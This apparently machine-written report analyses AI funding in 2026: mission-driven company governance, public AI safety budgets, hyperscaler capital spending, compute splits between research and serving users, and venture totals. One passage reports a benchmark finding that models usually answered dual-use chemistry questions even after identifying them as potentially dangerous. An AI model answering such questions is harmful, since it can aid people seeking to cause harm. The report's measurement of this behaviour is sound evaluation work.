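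A company can also issue a special class of shares that give their holders more control than their investment normally would. In 2023, Anthropic gave such shares to a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. The shares let the trust choose a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. Anthropic said at the time that a large enough supermajority of the other shareholders could still change the trust's powers without the trust's consent.

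Some funders give away their shares, though this does less for the company's mission than one might expect. Coefficient Giving now passes its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation immediately, but it may choose other recipients in future. If Coefficient puts $10 million into a company and the shares later double in value, the charity gets $20 million for bed nets and Coefficient gets nothing. The charity also gets nothing if the company fails.

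The donation keeps Coefficient's policy work independent, but it doesn't give the company a shareholder committed to AI safety. A malaria charity has good reason to want the highest price for its shares, because more money buys more nets. If the shares carry votes, the charity might well vote for whatever raises their value. Coefficient can still influence companies before it invests, by choosing which to back and what terms to ask for.

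It is clearest to count the money as a mission-driven investment in the year Coefficient pays it, and to count any money the charity makes from the shares separately, as global health funding, when it sells them.

### When later investors outnumber the first

Suppose a mission-driven fund buys 20% of a new company for $2 million. The company then raises three more rounds of funding, and new investors end up with 20% of the company each time. The first fund's share falls to 16%, then 12.8%, then about 10%. If the last round values the company at $1 billion, that stake is worth about $102 million, or about 51 times what the fund paid.

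This is a great financial success, but the later investors now own 49% of the company, and another round of the same size would raise their share to 59%. If every share has one vote, they could then remove the public benefit status even if the founders and the first fund both objected. They may not need to vote, because investors in large rounds often negotiate board seats and vetoes.

Anthropic is an extreme example. ImpactAlpha's *After Anthropic showdown, investors seek guardrails for responsible AI* reports that Omidyar Network, the Ford Foundation and the Nathan Cummings Foundation together invested $5 million in the company about two years before the article. In February 2026 alone, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, according to ImpactAlpha's *Shaping the algorithm*. That is 6,000 times the three foundations' investment. The foundations can't realistically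 outvote anyone, so they have to rely on the founders, the trust and whatever private influence they have.

So far the investors seem content. Mike Kubzansky of Omidyar Network calls Anthropic's refusal to allow uses in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, despite government pressure, "our investment thesis in action". The refusal is decent evidence that the company will stand by its principles even when doing so hurts it, but much weaker evidence that a $5 million stake influenced the decision.

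Smaller companies also depend on ordinary venture capital. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* (2026) counted nine disclosed investment rounds for specialist AI safety companies from January to May 2026, with about 45 investors. Lightspeed, a conventional venture firm, took part in three of the rounds. The nine rounds raised $439 million, compared with $626 million for 25 rounds in all of 2025. Two rounds of $150 million each, for Goodfire and for LMArena, which ranks AI models, made up more than two-thirds of the 2026 money. New Market Pitch sells market research and has a reason to make the market look exciting, but its figures for the individual rounds add up to its total.

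### Which companies count

Nearly every AI company states a public purpose, so stating one isn't enough to make a company mission-driven. A more useful test is what binds the company to its purpose, and who could enforce that purpose against investors who would earn more if the company dropped it.

Elicit makes an AI research assistant that finds and summarises scientific papers. It grew out of a nonprofit, is a public benefit corporation, and announced a $22 million funding round in February 2025. It passes the first part of the test but, like most public benefit corporations, is weaker on the second. It is the clearest example of a mission-driven company making an augmentation tool.

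Goodfire is harder to judge because its purpose mostly aligns with making a profit. If customers will pay to understand their AI models, making models easier to understand is good business, and outsiders can't tell whether Goodfire would do it at a loss. The same problem applies to the other companies in New Market Pitch's count, which were chosen by what they sell. A firm that sells monitoring software to banks may be useful for safety without accepting any limit on its profits.

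Some well-funded start-ups promise human-centred AI. Humans&, whose founders want AI to help people work together rather than replace them, raised $480 million in a single round in January 2026, several hundred times the amount in the first row of the epistemics table. If the company builds what it describes, its products could matter far more for human judgment than all of the small grants together. But promising such a product doesn't by itself limit how a company pursues profit. Customers might pay more for software that replaces staff, and the test is what would stop the company from selling it.

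Safe Superintelligence has a similar problem. It was founded in 2024 solely to build a safe superintelligence, and says its business model protects that work from short-term commercial pressure. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion. The protection seems to depend mainly on patient investors and sincere founders. That may work for years, but no publicly known trust or special share class would protect the mission if the investors lost patience.

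Anthropic meets the test better than either of these companies. It has public benefit status, a trust with power over its board, and a record of refusing some uses of its models. The table adds each case to the total.

| Company or group added | Money raised ($ million) | Running total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Elicit, February 2025 | 22 | 22 |
| Goodfire, February 2026 | 150 | 172 |
| Other AI safety companies, January–May 2026 | 289 | 461 |
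| Humans&, January 2026 | 480 | 941 |
| Safe Superintelligence, up to April 2025 | 3,000 | 3,941 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 only | 30,000 | 33,941 |

The total rises about 1,500-fold from the first row to the last, and a single Anthropic round makes up 88% of the last row's total. The rows cover different periods, so that total isn't one year's funding. OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, so a definition based on legal status alone would include it and raise the total further.

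Anthropic fits the definitions of both a mission-driven company and a frontier lab. It has some of the strongest protections, but including it makes the mission-driven category useless for measuring small funders. In comparisons of funding, it belongs with the other frontier labs because, like them, it spends most of what it raises on chips, computing time and highly paid researchers. Safe Superintelligence belongs there too if its money goes on training advanced models.

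Without them, a reasonable figure for 2025 is about $650 million, which is New Market Pitch's $626 million plus Elicit's $22 million. The total for companies that accept a real constraint on profit is probably lower, since many of the safety start-ups may accept none. The $650 million is slightly more than the $566 million that the main AI safety funders gave that year, but most of it seems to have come from investors who expect a normal return.

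## Public research money

Governments also pay for AI research, but only a small part of their money goes to safety. Greenberg reported that UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's largest public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, or about £400 million a year. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which studies the dangers of advanced models, is due to get £60 million a year over the same period.

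### How the money reaches researchers

Public money starts with an appropriation, a law that lets an agency spend up to a certain amount. The agency designs a programme, holds a competition and signs awards with the winners, then often pays them in yearly instalments.

Two US government agencies, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the National Science Foundation (NSF), recently set up AI Forge to fund university research on understanding AI models, controlling them and protecting them from attack. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, each university can submit one short proposal per round, and a governing council invites some teams to a "Pitch Day" and chooses the winners. A nonprofit, Riverside Research, then negotiates a subcontract with each winner, who has 12 months to do the work. In August the programme had 129 participating institutions and no active projects.

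The appropriation itself can take more than a year. In June, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had its 2026 appropriation, Congress was still working on 2027, and officials had started on 2028.

A president's budget request is a poor guide to what an agency will get. According to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*, the White House asked for $3.9 billion for the NSF for 2026, and Congress gave the agency $8.75 billion. For 2027, the White House asked for about $4.0 billion.

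An authorisation gives a programme a legal basis and permits later funding, but Congress must still appropriate the money. In June a House committee advanced a bill to authorise funding for NIST's AI testing centre (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026), but the vote added no money to the centre's budget.

The British government sets budgets for several years at once, although Parliament still votes on each year's spending. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) publishes the research plans, but warns that it may move money between years and that its final spending may differ from these figures (DSIT, 2025).

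### Research, computers and safety

Totals for "public AI funding" usually combine three kinds of spending. The largest is often general research, which includes using AI to do other science. In July, the US government pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed research (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Money for a project that uses AI to design better batteries could be very well spent, but it isn't AI safety funding. The White House's science adviser said total federal research funding would fall in 2027, so some of the $5 billion may replace other research funding.

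Governments also buy computers for researchers to share. Britain opened Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, in July 2025 and plans a twentyfold expansion of its public AI computing. In the US, the House passed a bill with $30 million for a similar national resource, according to MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*. Shared computing is the public spending most like the hyperscalers' capex, and it can be far larger than spending on safety. Canada's 2024 federal budget set aside C$2 billion over five years for AI computing, 40 times the C$50 million it set aside over the same period for a Canadian AI Safety Institute.

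Safety programmes are the smallest of the three. Britain's 2025 spending review included £2 billion for the government's AI plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, but only about 12% of that was safety money: £240 million for the AI Security Institute (AISI).

Some programmes are hard to classify. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, runs a programme to help AI agents deal with one another securely on people's behalf. This is reasonable safety research, but if it works, it will also make agents more useful and probably increase demand for them.

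### Current budgets

The American testing centre in the table was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until this autumn, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Canada's institute also uses the abbreviation CAISI, so it's easy to attribute a figure to the wrong country.

| Body or programme | Amount | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
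| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million | April 2025 to March 2026 | Budget |
| UK AI Security Institute | £60 million a year | April 2026 to March 2030 | Plan |
| Alignment Project (UK-led) | £27 million | First round | Awarded; includes company and charity money |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Whole programme | Programme budget |
| ARIA, Scaling Trust | Nearly £50 million | Whole programme | Programme budget; some calls still open |
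| CAISSI (US) | $11 million | October 2025 to September 2026 | Budget |
| CAISSI (US) | $28 million | October 2026 to September 2027 | President's request |
| AI Forge (US) | Up to $1.5 million per project | 12 months | Cap in the first round |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Five years from 2024 | Plan in the 2024 budget |
| EU research and digital programmes | €1 billion a year | Each year | European Commission's target for AI of all kinds |

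Sources differ slightly on CAISI's small budget. Gates and Szakal give $11 million, while *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, gives $10 million and puts the British institute's budget at about eight times as much. That implies about $80 million for AISI, which matches £60 million at roughly $1.33 to the pound.

The table has no total for AI Forge because DARPA's *AI Forge* doesn't include one. If the program funded five projects per round (the number is a guess) at the full $1.5 million each, with a round every six months, it would award $15 million a year.

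If ARIA's two programmes each last four years, which is also an assumption, public funding for AI safety would total roughly $134 million a year. AISI would contribute $80 million, ARIA about $36 million, CAISSI $11 million and Canada about $7 million. The total is about 7% of the $1.85 billion that the main philanthropic funders of AI safety expect to give in 2026. The true share is higher because the total leaves out AI Forge and all EU spending, but public funding would have to be many times larger to match the philanthropic figure.

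### Where public totals go wrong

Treating lifetime budgets as annual spending causes some of the largest errors. ARIA's two programmes are worth about £109 million in total, which would be about half of its planned £220 million budget for 2026/27 if it were all spent in that year. Treating AISI's £240 million as annual spending would overstate its yearly budget fourfold.

A programme's headline total can also stay the same when its plans change. ARIA intended to give £18 million of its Safeguarded AI money to one nonprofit to develop machine learning methods. It later cancelled that part in a "strategic pivot", but ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* still gives the programme's backing as £59 million. That total could still be right, because the agency may have moved the £18 million to other safety projects, but a list of individual awards that included the cancelled one would be wrong.

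Governments often announce the same money more than once. The £240 million for AISI appeared in the spending review, and DSIT published it again four months later as £60 million a year. AISI opened a £5 million Challenge Fund for outside researchers in March 2025. That money presumably comes out of the institute's budget, so adding it to the £240 million would count it twice.

The Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend, is harder to measure. It launched in July 2025 with over £15 million. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced another £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million. Adding the two published totals would count the launch money twice. DIGIT reported that the launch offer also included up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and it's unclear whether the £27 million includes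 any of these.

Companies and charities provide some of the project's £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. AISI, UKRI and ARIA also fund it, and their shares are probably already in their own budgets. It's safest to leave the project out of a total for public spending, as the $134 million figure does.

More than 800 teams applied to UK AISI's Alignment Project, and 60 won grants averaging about £450,000. In February AISI said a second round would open in the summer. It now says in *The Alignment Project* that the whole £27 million was awarded in the first round and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

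Year-to-year budget changes can also be misleading. ASME describes the president's 2027 request for NIST as a 55% cut, but NIST's 2026 budget included about $663 million for outside projects that members of Congress had picked. Excluding that money, the proposed cut is 28%. CAISI would grow, from 1.3% of NIST's laboratory budget to 3.8%.

### One call, five partners

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* announced a call for proposals worth up to $10 million. Google DeepMind's partners are Schmidt Sciences, ARIA, Google.org (Google's charitable arm) and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation between AI systems. They want to know what could go wrong when many agents with different owners interact. For example, rival shops' pricing agents might learn to keep prices high without being told to.

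The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* also gives the full $10 million. *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* (2026), a notice from the Israeli university Technion, lists the call under Schmidt Sciences' name. Both descriptions are reasonable, but a researcher who credited each of the five partners with the full amount would count $50 million instead of $10 million.

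Splitting the money correctly requires knowing who pays for which project. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, one or more of the partners will fund each winner. ARIA's share is public money and may come from Scaling Trust, one of the programmes that inspired the call. Schmidt's share is presumably part of the $20 million that Manifund expects it to give in 2026. Google DeepMind's share is corporate spending. If this is all right, the call doesn't need its own row in any of the totals.

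Projects last one or two years and can receive up to $1 million. Schmidt Sciences funds longer projects through a series of one-year gifts and doesn't guarantee the later ones. If it backed a two-year project for $800,000, it might pay $400,000 at first and decide on the rest after seeing progress. Applications closed in August and the partners planned to announce decisions in the autumn, so most of the money will probably reach researchers in 2027 or later.

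Grants of the same size don't always buy the same amount of research. Schmidt Sciences lets universities spend at most 10% of an award on overheads, such as buildings and administration, so a $1 million award leaves at least $900,000 for the project. AI Forge's $1.5 million cap includes overheads, so a university that charges overheads at 50% of project costs would have $1 million left for the project. But the cap excludes computing, so a project that needs a lot of computing could still be better off with AI Forge.

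### What public bodies have besides money

Public institutes can do some things that a foundation with the same budget can't. AISI says it has "priority access to top models", which lets its staff study systems that most researchers can't examine as closely. Governments can also bring rivals together. DARPA planned AI Forge's research topics at a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and more than fifteen chief AI officers from defence, intelligence and other agencies.

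CAISSI does some of its work through a research agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, rather than through grants. Under this type of agreement, a federal laboratory can contribute staff and equipment but can't give its partner cash. In October the partnership produced its first test, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). CAISSI chose the subject. Scale tried the test on about 30 models and found that they usually answered questions even when they identified them as potentially dangerous. The questions are secret so that companies can't train their models on them. CAISSI's $11 million doesn't include what Scale spent.

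Legal authority is the biggest advantage a government can have, though CAISSI has very little of it. Grants can't buy this authority, and budget comparisons don't include it. American safety regulators crash-test cars, publish the results and set standards that carmakers must meet, but AI companies work with CAISSI voluntarily. In September, President Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. The EU has gone much further. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue.

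CAISI needs staff who can use these advantages, but it has had trouble keeping its leaders. The government hired a director in April and dismissed them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The head of NIST has been doing both jobs since then. Other staff have left, and the centre has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear that this will weaken unwelcome findings, while others think it could bring the centre more money and attention.

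More money would help CAISI hire, but it wouldn't stop a government from dismissing directors or make companies cooperate. AISI looks much more stable, with over 100 technical staff. It says it is "scaling rapidly", but its planned budget falls by 9% this year, to £60 million, and then stays flat until 2030. DSIT describes this as enough to "maintain current operations". With inflation of 2% a year, £60 million would buy about 6% less in 2029/30 than it does now.

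Both institutes also compete for staff with groups that philanthropists fund. Coefficient Giving's commitment to Redwood Research averages $35 million a year, more than three times CAISSI's budget.

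## Capital expenditure by the largest technology companies

Fitzgerald reports that the four hyperscalers spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $2.3 billion a day. At that rate, they spend as much in less than an hour and a half as public AI safety programmes spend in a year. But much of the capital expenditure pays for running products people already use, and probably only a minority pays for research into new AI systems.

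### From cash to computing time

The companies usually fund capex with cash from their existing businesses, such as advertising at Alphabet and Meta. Their free cash flow, the cash left after capex, totaled $62 billion across the four companies in the year to September, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, capex at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta exceeded the cash their businesses brought in. A company in that position has to use its savings, borrow or sell shares.

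Alphabet often orders equipment years ahead. It has $924 billion of purchase commitments and another $152 billion of obligations, mostly for leases that haven't started. The purchase commitments become capex only as Alphabet receives and pays for the equipment. Some will never become capex, because they also cover energy and inventory for its chip sales business.

Installing the machines also takes time. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI computing power equal to about 20 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip), according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of these were running if chips take three months to go from sale to use, or about 12 million if they take six. Data centres take much longer to build. Meta will start renting one large project in Texas in 2028 and another in Louisiana in 2029.

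Alphabet divides its computing capacity between cloud customers, its own products and training models. Its management said in July that frontier AI development comes first, followed by Search, YouTube and Cloud, according to the summary in Statementdog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Cloud customers want more capacity than Alphabet's own data centres can supply, so it also rents from companies such as SpaceX. Pichai (2026) told investors in the *Q2 2026 earnings call* that cloud revenue had grown 82% in a year.

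Many of the biggest cloud customers are frontier labs, and the cloud companies own stakes in some of them. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) takes its figure from Anthropic's IPO filing. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts the contracts in the same filing at $800 billion. Whichever total is right, adding it to the hyperscalers' capex would double-count many of the chips that Anthropic rents.

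### Spending in 2026 and forecasts for 2027

The table gives Fitzgerald's figures in billions of dollars. Microsoft's third-quarter figure is what remains of the total after subtracting the other three.

| Company | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Made in July | Made in October | Spent, July–September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 | 79 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 | 51 |
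| Microsoft | 140+ (estimate) | 175 | 170 | About 45 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 | 35 |
| **Total** | **640+** | **720–745** | **720–740** | **Over 210** |

The same four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024 and $410 billion in 2025. Spending $730 billion this year would be a 78% increase.

Microsoft's cut in October came from late deliveries by outside suppliers, so it doesn't mean the company wants less capacity. More delays could follow. Meta has to spend $49 billion in the last quarter, 41% more than in the third, to reach even the low end of its forecast. If it misses, some of its 2026 capex will move to 2027.

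None of the four has given a total for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will likely spend $1 trillion together. The research firm TrendForce forecasts that nine companies will spend over $1.5 trillion, up 60% from $957 billion in 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. If the four increased their spending by the same 60%, they would spend nearly $1.2 trillion. Epoch AI warned in May that rapid growth is not guaranteed after 2026, because AI capex was already approaching $1 trillion a year, or about 3% of US GDP.

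### Why the totals differ

The totals differ partly because they cover different companies. TrendForce adds Oracle and four Chinese firms (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu) to the four hyperscalers, but these five probably don't explain the whole gap. TrendForce's growth rate implies about $465 billion for the nine companies in 2025, only $55 billion more than the four hyperscalers spent. In 2026 the gap is about $227 billion, and the other five would have to quadruple their spending in a year to account for it. More likely, TrendForce counts some spending that the four companies' forecasts leave out, or expects them to exceed those forecasts.

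Leases also make capex figures harder to compare. A finance lease is a long rental that accountants treat much like a purchase with borrowed money. Meta's capex includes the principal it repays on these leases, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). Amazon's forecast is for cash capex, while Fitzgerald's quarterly figure for Amazon adds finance leases. This mismatch may explain why subtracting the year's spending so far from the forecasts leaves Amazon and Microsoft about $93 billion for the last quarter, though they spent about $124 billion in the third.

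In July, the data company FactSet estimated hyperscalers' capital expenditure for 2026 at near $800 billion, including finance leases and customer prepayments (EconoTimes, *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision*, 2026). The four companies' own forecasts at the time totaled $720–745 billion.

Some leased buildings hardly appear in capex while they are being built. Meta's projects in Louisiana and Texas are expected to cost $41 billion. Meta will invest 20% of that, about $8 billion, and then rent the buildings. Fitzgerald isn't sure whether even the $8 billion will count as Meta's capex. A survey of data centre construction would include the full $41 billion.

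Totals can also cover different years. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, six months before the calendar year ends. If spending grows by 70% a year, the total for the year to June is about 23% lower than the total for the calendar year. At that rate, two articles could correctly report spending on the same Microsoft building programme as $130 billion and $170 billion.

Rising prices increase capex without adding computing power. If memory makes up a fifth of a server's cost and the price of memory doubles, the server costs 20% more. But AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, and this has had a much larger effect than rising prices so far. The world's AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, while hyperscaler capex grew by about 70%.

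### Turning capex into a yearly cost

Depreciation is the yearly charge for a long-lived asset. Alphabet expects to spend about $200 billion in 2026, and the calculation below uses its split between servers and data centres as an example. It assumes that the data centres last 20 years, which is within Alphabet's range of seven to 40.

- Servers and networking equipment are 65% of the total, or $130 billion. Over six years, that is $21.7 billion a year.
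- Data centres are the other 35%, or $70 billion. Over 20 years, that is $3.5 billion a year.

The yearly charge is therefore about $25 billion, an eighth of what Alphabet spends. It would be $31.7 billion if the buildings lasted only seven years and $23.4 billion if they lasted 40. How long the servers last matters more. If newer chips made the servers worthless after four years, the charge would be $36 billion even if the buildings lasted 20 years.

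This is a simplification, because Alphabet's 65% figure covers one quarter of spending on technical infrastructure, which is most but not all of its capex. Also, land doesn't depreciate, and companies start depreciating a server only when it is ready for use.

Depreciation charges from successive years add up. If Alphabet spent $200 billion every year on the same mix, its depreciation would grow by about $25 billion a year and reach $151 billion in the sixth year. Rising depreciation would therefore keep reducing its profits long after its capex had stopped growing. Alphabet's depreciation was already increasing before this year's spending, and Converge Digest reported that it rose 41% in the year to the third quarter of 2025.

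### How much of it shapes future AI

New servers can let more people use existing AI models or help researchers develop new ones. Research has a more direct effect on what AI becomes. Estimating how much computing goes to research requires knowing how much of the world's AI computing the frontier labs use and what share of that they use for research.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power used by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI at the end of 2025. Its middle estimates range from 0.6 million H100 equivalents for SpaceXAI to 1.7 million for OpenAI, and total about 6.1 million. That is 38% of the computing power in operation if chips take three months to install, or 51% if they take six. The rest runs smaller developers' models, scientific and video models, and recommender systems, which choose the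 posts and adverts people see on sites such as Instagram.

The labs divide their computing between research and serving users roughly as follows. The OpenAI and 2025 Anthropic figures come from Epoch AI, and the 2026 figures come from Downing.

| Lab and period | Research and training | Serving users |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion (60%) | $2.7 billion (40%) |
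| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | Most of $8.9 billion | Less than a third |

Epoch AI found that final training runs, which produce the finished model, use a small fraction of research computing, and that most of the rest goes to experiments and other research. At the Chinese developer MiniMax, final runs took about 12% of research computing in 2025, excluding its Hailuo models, and the share at OpenAI was similar.

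If the five labs use 38% of the world's AI computing and devote 55% of that to research, their research uses about a fifth of the total. Final training runs would use only 2–3%. Under other assumptions about installation times and how the labs divide their computing, the research share could range from about 15% to a third.

If a fifth of the hyperscalers' $730 billion goes to research and training, that is about $150 billion. This is probably too high, because not all of their capex is for AI. Amazon's cloud business, for example, accounted for only $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in capex in the third quarter, and Amazon also spends on warehouses and delivery.

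An estimate based on the labs' own computing costs is lower. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. If half of that goes to research, its research spending would be $25 billion. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months, according to Sacra. If its spending stays at the third-quarter level and 60% goes to research, it will spend about $17 billion on research this year. The two labs had nearly half of the five labs' computing at the end of 2025, so their combined $42 billion implies that the total for all five would be about $90 billion.

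Although one method counts machines when companies buy them and the other counts a year's use, the two suggest that research and training by the frontier labs costs roughly $100 billion a year, a modest share of the capex boom. That share will probably grow, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing faster than the rest of the industry. Anthropic now spends nearly $10 billion a quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Epoch AI calculates that if the two labs had a fifth of the world's AI computing and grew a third faster than the total, their share would double in two and a half years.

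Research computing affects progress because researchers need it to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the rate of software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45, where the labour can come from people or AI. In this model, doubling research computing with the same labour makes progress 37% faster. The exponents are assumptions, but it is plausible that more computing speeds up progress, with diminishing returns unless there are also more ideas to test.

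Research and serving users overlap. Customers' payments help fund research, labs have a strong reason to improve the products those customers buy, and some of what users type becomes training data. Research computing also has many purposes, including safety. Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research computing in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

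### What the companies don't report

The hyperscalers don't publish enough information to divide their capital expenditure between research and serving users. Google has said that about half of its machine learning computing goes to Google Cloud, but some of that half may be used for training, since nine of the ten top AI labs used Google Cloud in 2025. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's AI computing, with a range of 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents. It knows little about the size of Amazon's and Microsoft's own frontier AI projects.

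OpenAI's 50–50 split between research and serving users excludes the computing Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Epoch AI thinks including it could raise OpenAI's total computing by about 25%. All of the increase would be for serving users, so the research share would fall from 50% to 40%.

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that labs report how they allocate their computing, and included a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want much more detail. A company would log all the chip time it uses and might publish a breakdown every two weeks, which an outside auditor would check. The breakdown would separate serving customers, research that makes AI more capable, other research, and idle machines. It would also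 show how much of the computing used to serve customers feeds back into training. Dean and Larsen admit that "capabilities" research is hard to define, and a company that wanted to look cautious could misclassify some of its work or do it on computers that aren't counted.

Their scheme would still put all customer use in one category, so it wouldn't separate agents from augmentation tools.

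## Venture investment in AI and in agents

Venture investment is easier to sort by product than the hyperscalers' spending because each round goes to a named company. Start-ups worldwide raised roughly $700 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 70% of which went to AI companies. Agent companies raised anywhere from about $5 billion to more than $230 billion, depending mostly on whether OpenAI and Anthropic are counted among them.

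### What an announced round contains

Before a funding round, a company and its investors agree on what the company is worth without the new money. The headline valuation is that figure plus the new money. According to *Venture Monitor*, a quarterly report on US venture capital (Stanford, Zheng and Gao, 2026), investors valued Anthropic at $900 billion in May and put in $65 billion, so its valuation after the round was $965 billion. If they had all paid the same price per share, they would have received 6.7% of the company. But the headline valuation is based on the highest price in a round, and some investors pay less.

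The $65 billion also overstates the new money, because investors had committed $15 billion of it earlier. Huxiu's *资本即产能* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that Google led a $10 billion part of the round and Amazon a $5 billion part. These are probably the earlier commitments, since they add up to $15 billion.

Investors often pay for a large round in stages, called tranches. For example, a start-up might get $200 million on signing and another $300 million once it reaches a sales target. If it misses the target, it may never get the $300 million, though the press will already have reported a $500 million round.

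An investor that sells computing can also pay partly in credits for its own cloud service. If a cloud company invests $1 billion and $600 million of that is credits, the start-up has only $400 million in cash for salaries and anything it buys from other companies. The credits probably cost the cloud company less than $600 million to provide, because its prices include a profit. When an investor buys existing shares from employees, the money goes to them rather than to the company.

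### Totals through September 2026

Crunchbase, CB Insights and PitchBook keep databases of start-up funding. PitchBook publishes its US figures with the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), a trade group. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG publishes its own quarterly totals.

| Tracker | Area | January–September 2026 ($ billion) | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crunchbase | World | 679 | About 72% (estimate) |
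| CB Insights | World | 698 | 71% |
| KPMG | World | About 731 | No figure |
| PitchBook-NVCA | United States | 516 | 83% |

The Crunchbase total comes from Huxiu, and the CB Insights figures come from the Russian newspaper Kommersant's report *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026). *AI takes 83% of US venture investment* (Didymus, 2026) gives the PitchBook-NVCA total, and *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) gives AI's exact share of that total, 82.7%.

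KPMG's total of $731.3 billion for the first three quarters of 2026 combines $560.4 billion for the first half, from KPMG (2026), with $170.9 billion for the third quarter, from Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026). KPMG's full-year record is $750.9 billion, set in 2021, so another $20 billion in the last quarter of 2026 would beat it.

Crunchbase's AI total also has to be added up from quarterly figures. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, puts AI funding at $242 billion in the first quarter. Riley (2026) reports in *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* that AI took more than 70% of the second quarter's $205 billion, or at least $144 billion. International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) gives $102 billion for the third quarter. The three quarters add up to at least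 $488 billion, close to CB Insights' $495.5 billion.

### Why the trackers disagree

A summary at the top of Huxiu's article describes the $679 billion as US investment, though the article itself correctly gives it as a worldwide total. The error overstates US investment by about a third.

Trackers also report different totals for the same place and period. For 2025, SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026) gives a worldwide total of $512 billion, and KPMG's *Venture Pulse* (2026) gives slightly more. KPMG uses PitchBook's data, so the two figures aren't independent. PitchBook's total was 16% higher than Crunchbase's $440 billion, even though the year had already ended.

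Part of the problem is deciding what counts as a venture deal. For example, CB Insights' list of the largest European fundraisings in the third quarter includes $2.2 billion for Liverpool Football Club.

The totals also depend on when each tracker counts a round. CB Insights reports that OpenAI raised $10 billion in the third quarter, more than any other company. Crunchbase's largest rounds that quarter were $5 billion each, for Databricks, a data software company, and Safe Superintelligence. Crunchbase must therefore have counted OpenAI's $10 billion in another quarter or left it out. This difference accounts for over a third of the $28 billion gap between the two trackers' totals for the quarter.

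Totals also change as trackers learn about more deals. In July, Crunchbase put the total for the first half of 2026 at $510 billion, but its nine-month total implies about $520 billion for those six months.

The AI label is even looser. PitchBook includes the payments company Stripe and the betting market Polymarket in its AI category, as well as in other categories. Both surely use AI, but few people would call either an AI company. The broad label probably helps explain why PitchBook's AI share is higher than the others, though the two biggest AI fundraisers are also American.

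AI start-ups raised about $490 billion worldwide in nine months, which is a reasonable estimate for most purposes. The trackers' totals for all start-ups are less consistent than their totals for AI.

### What is left without the largest rounds

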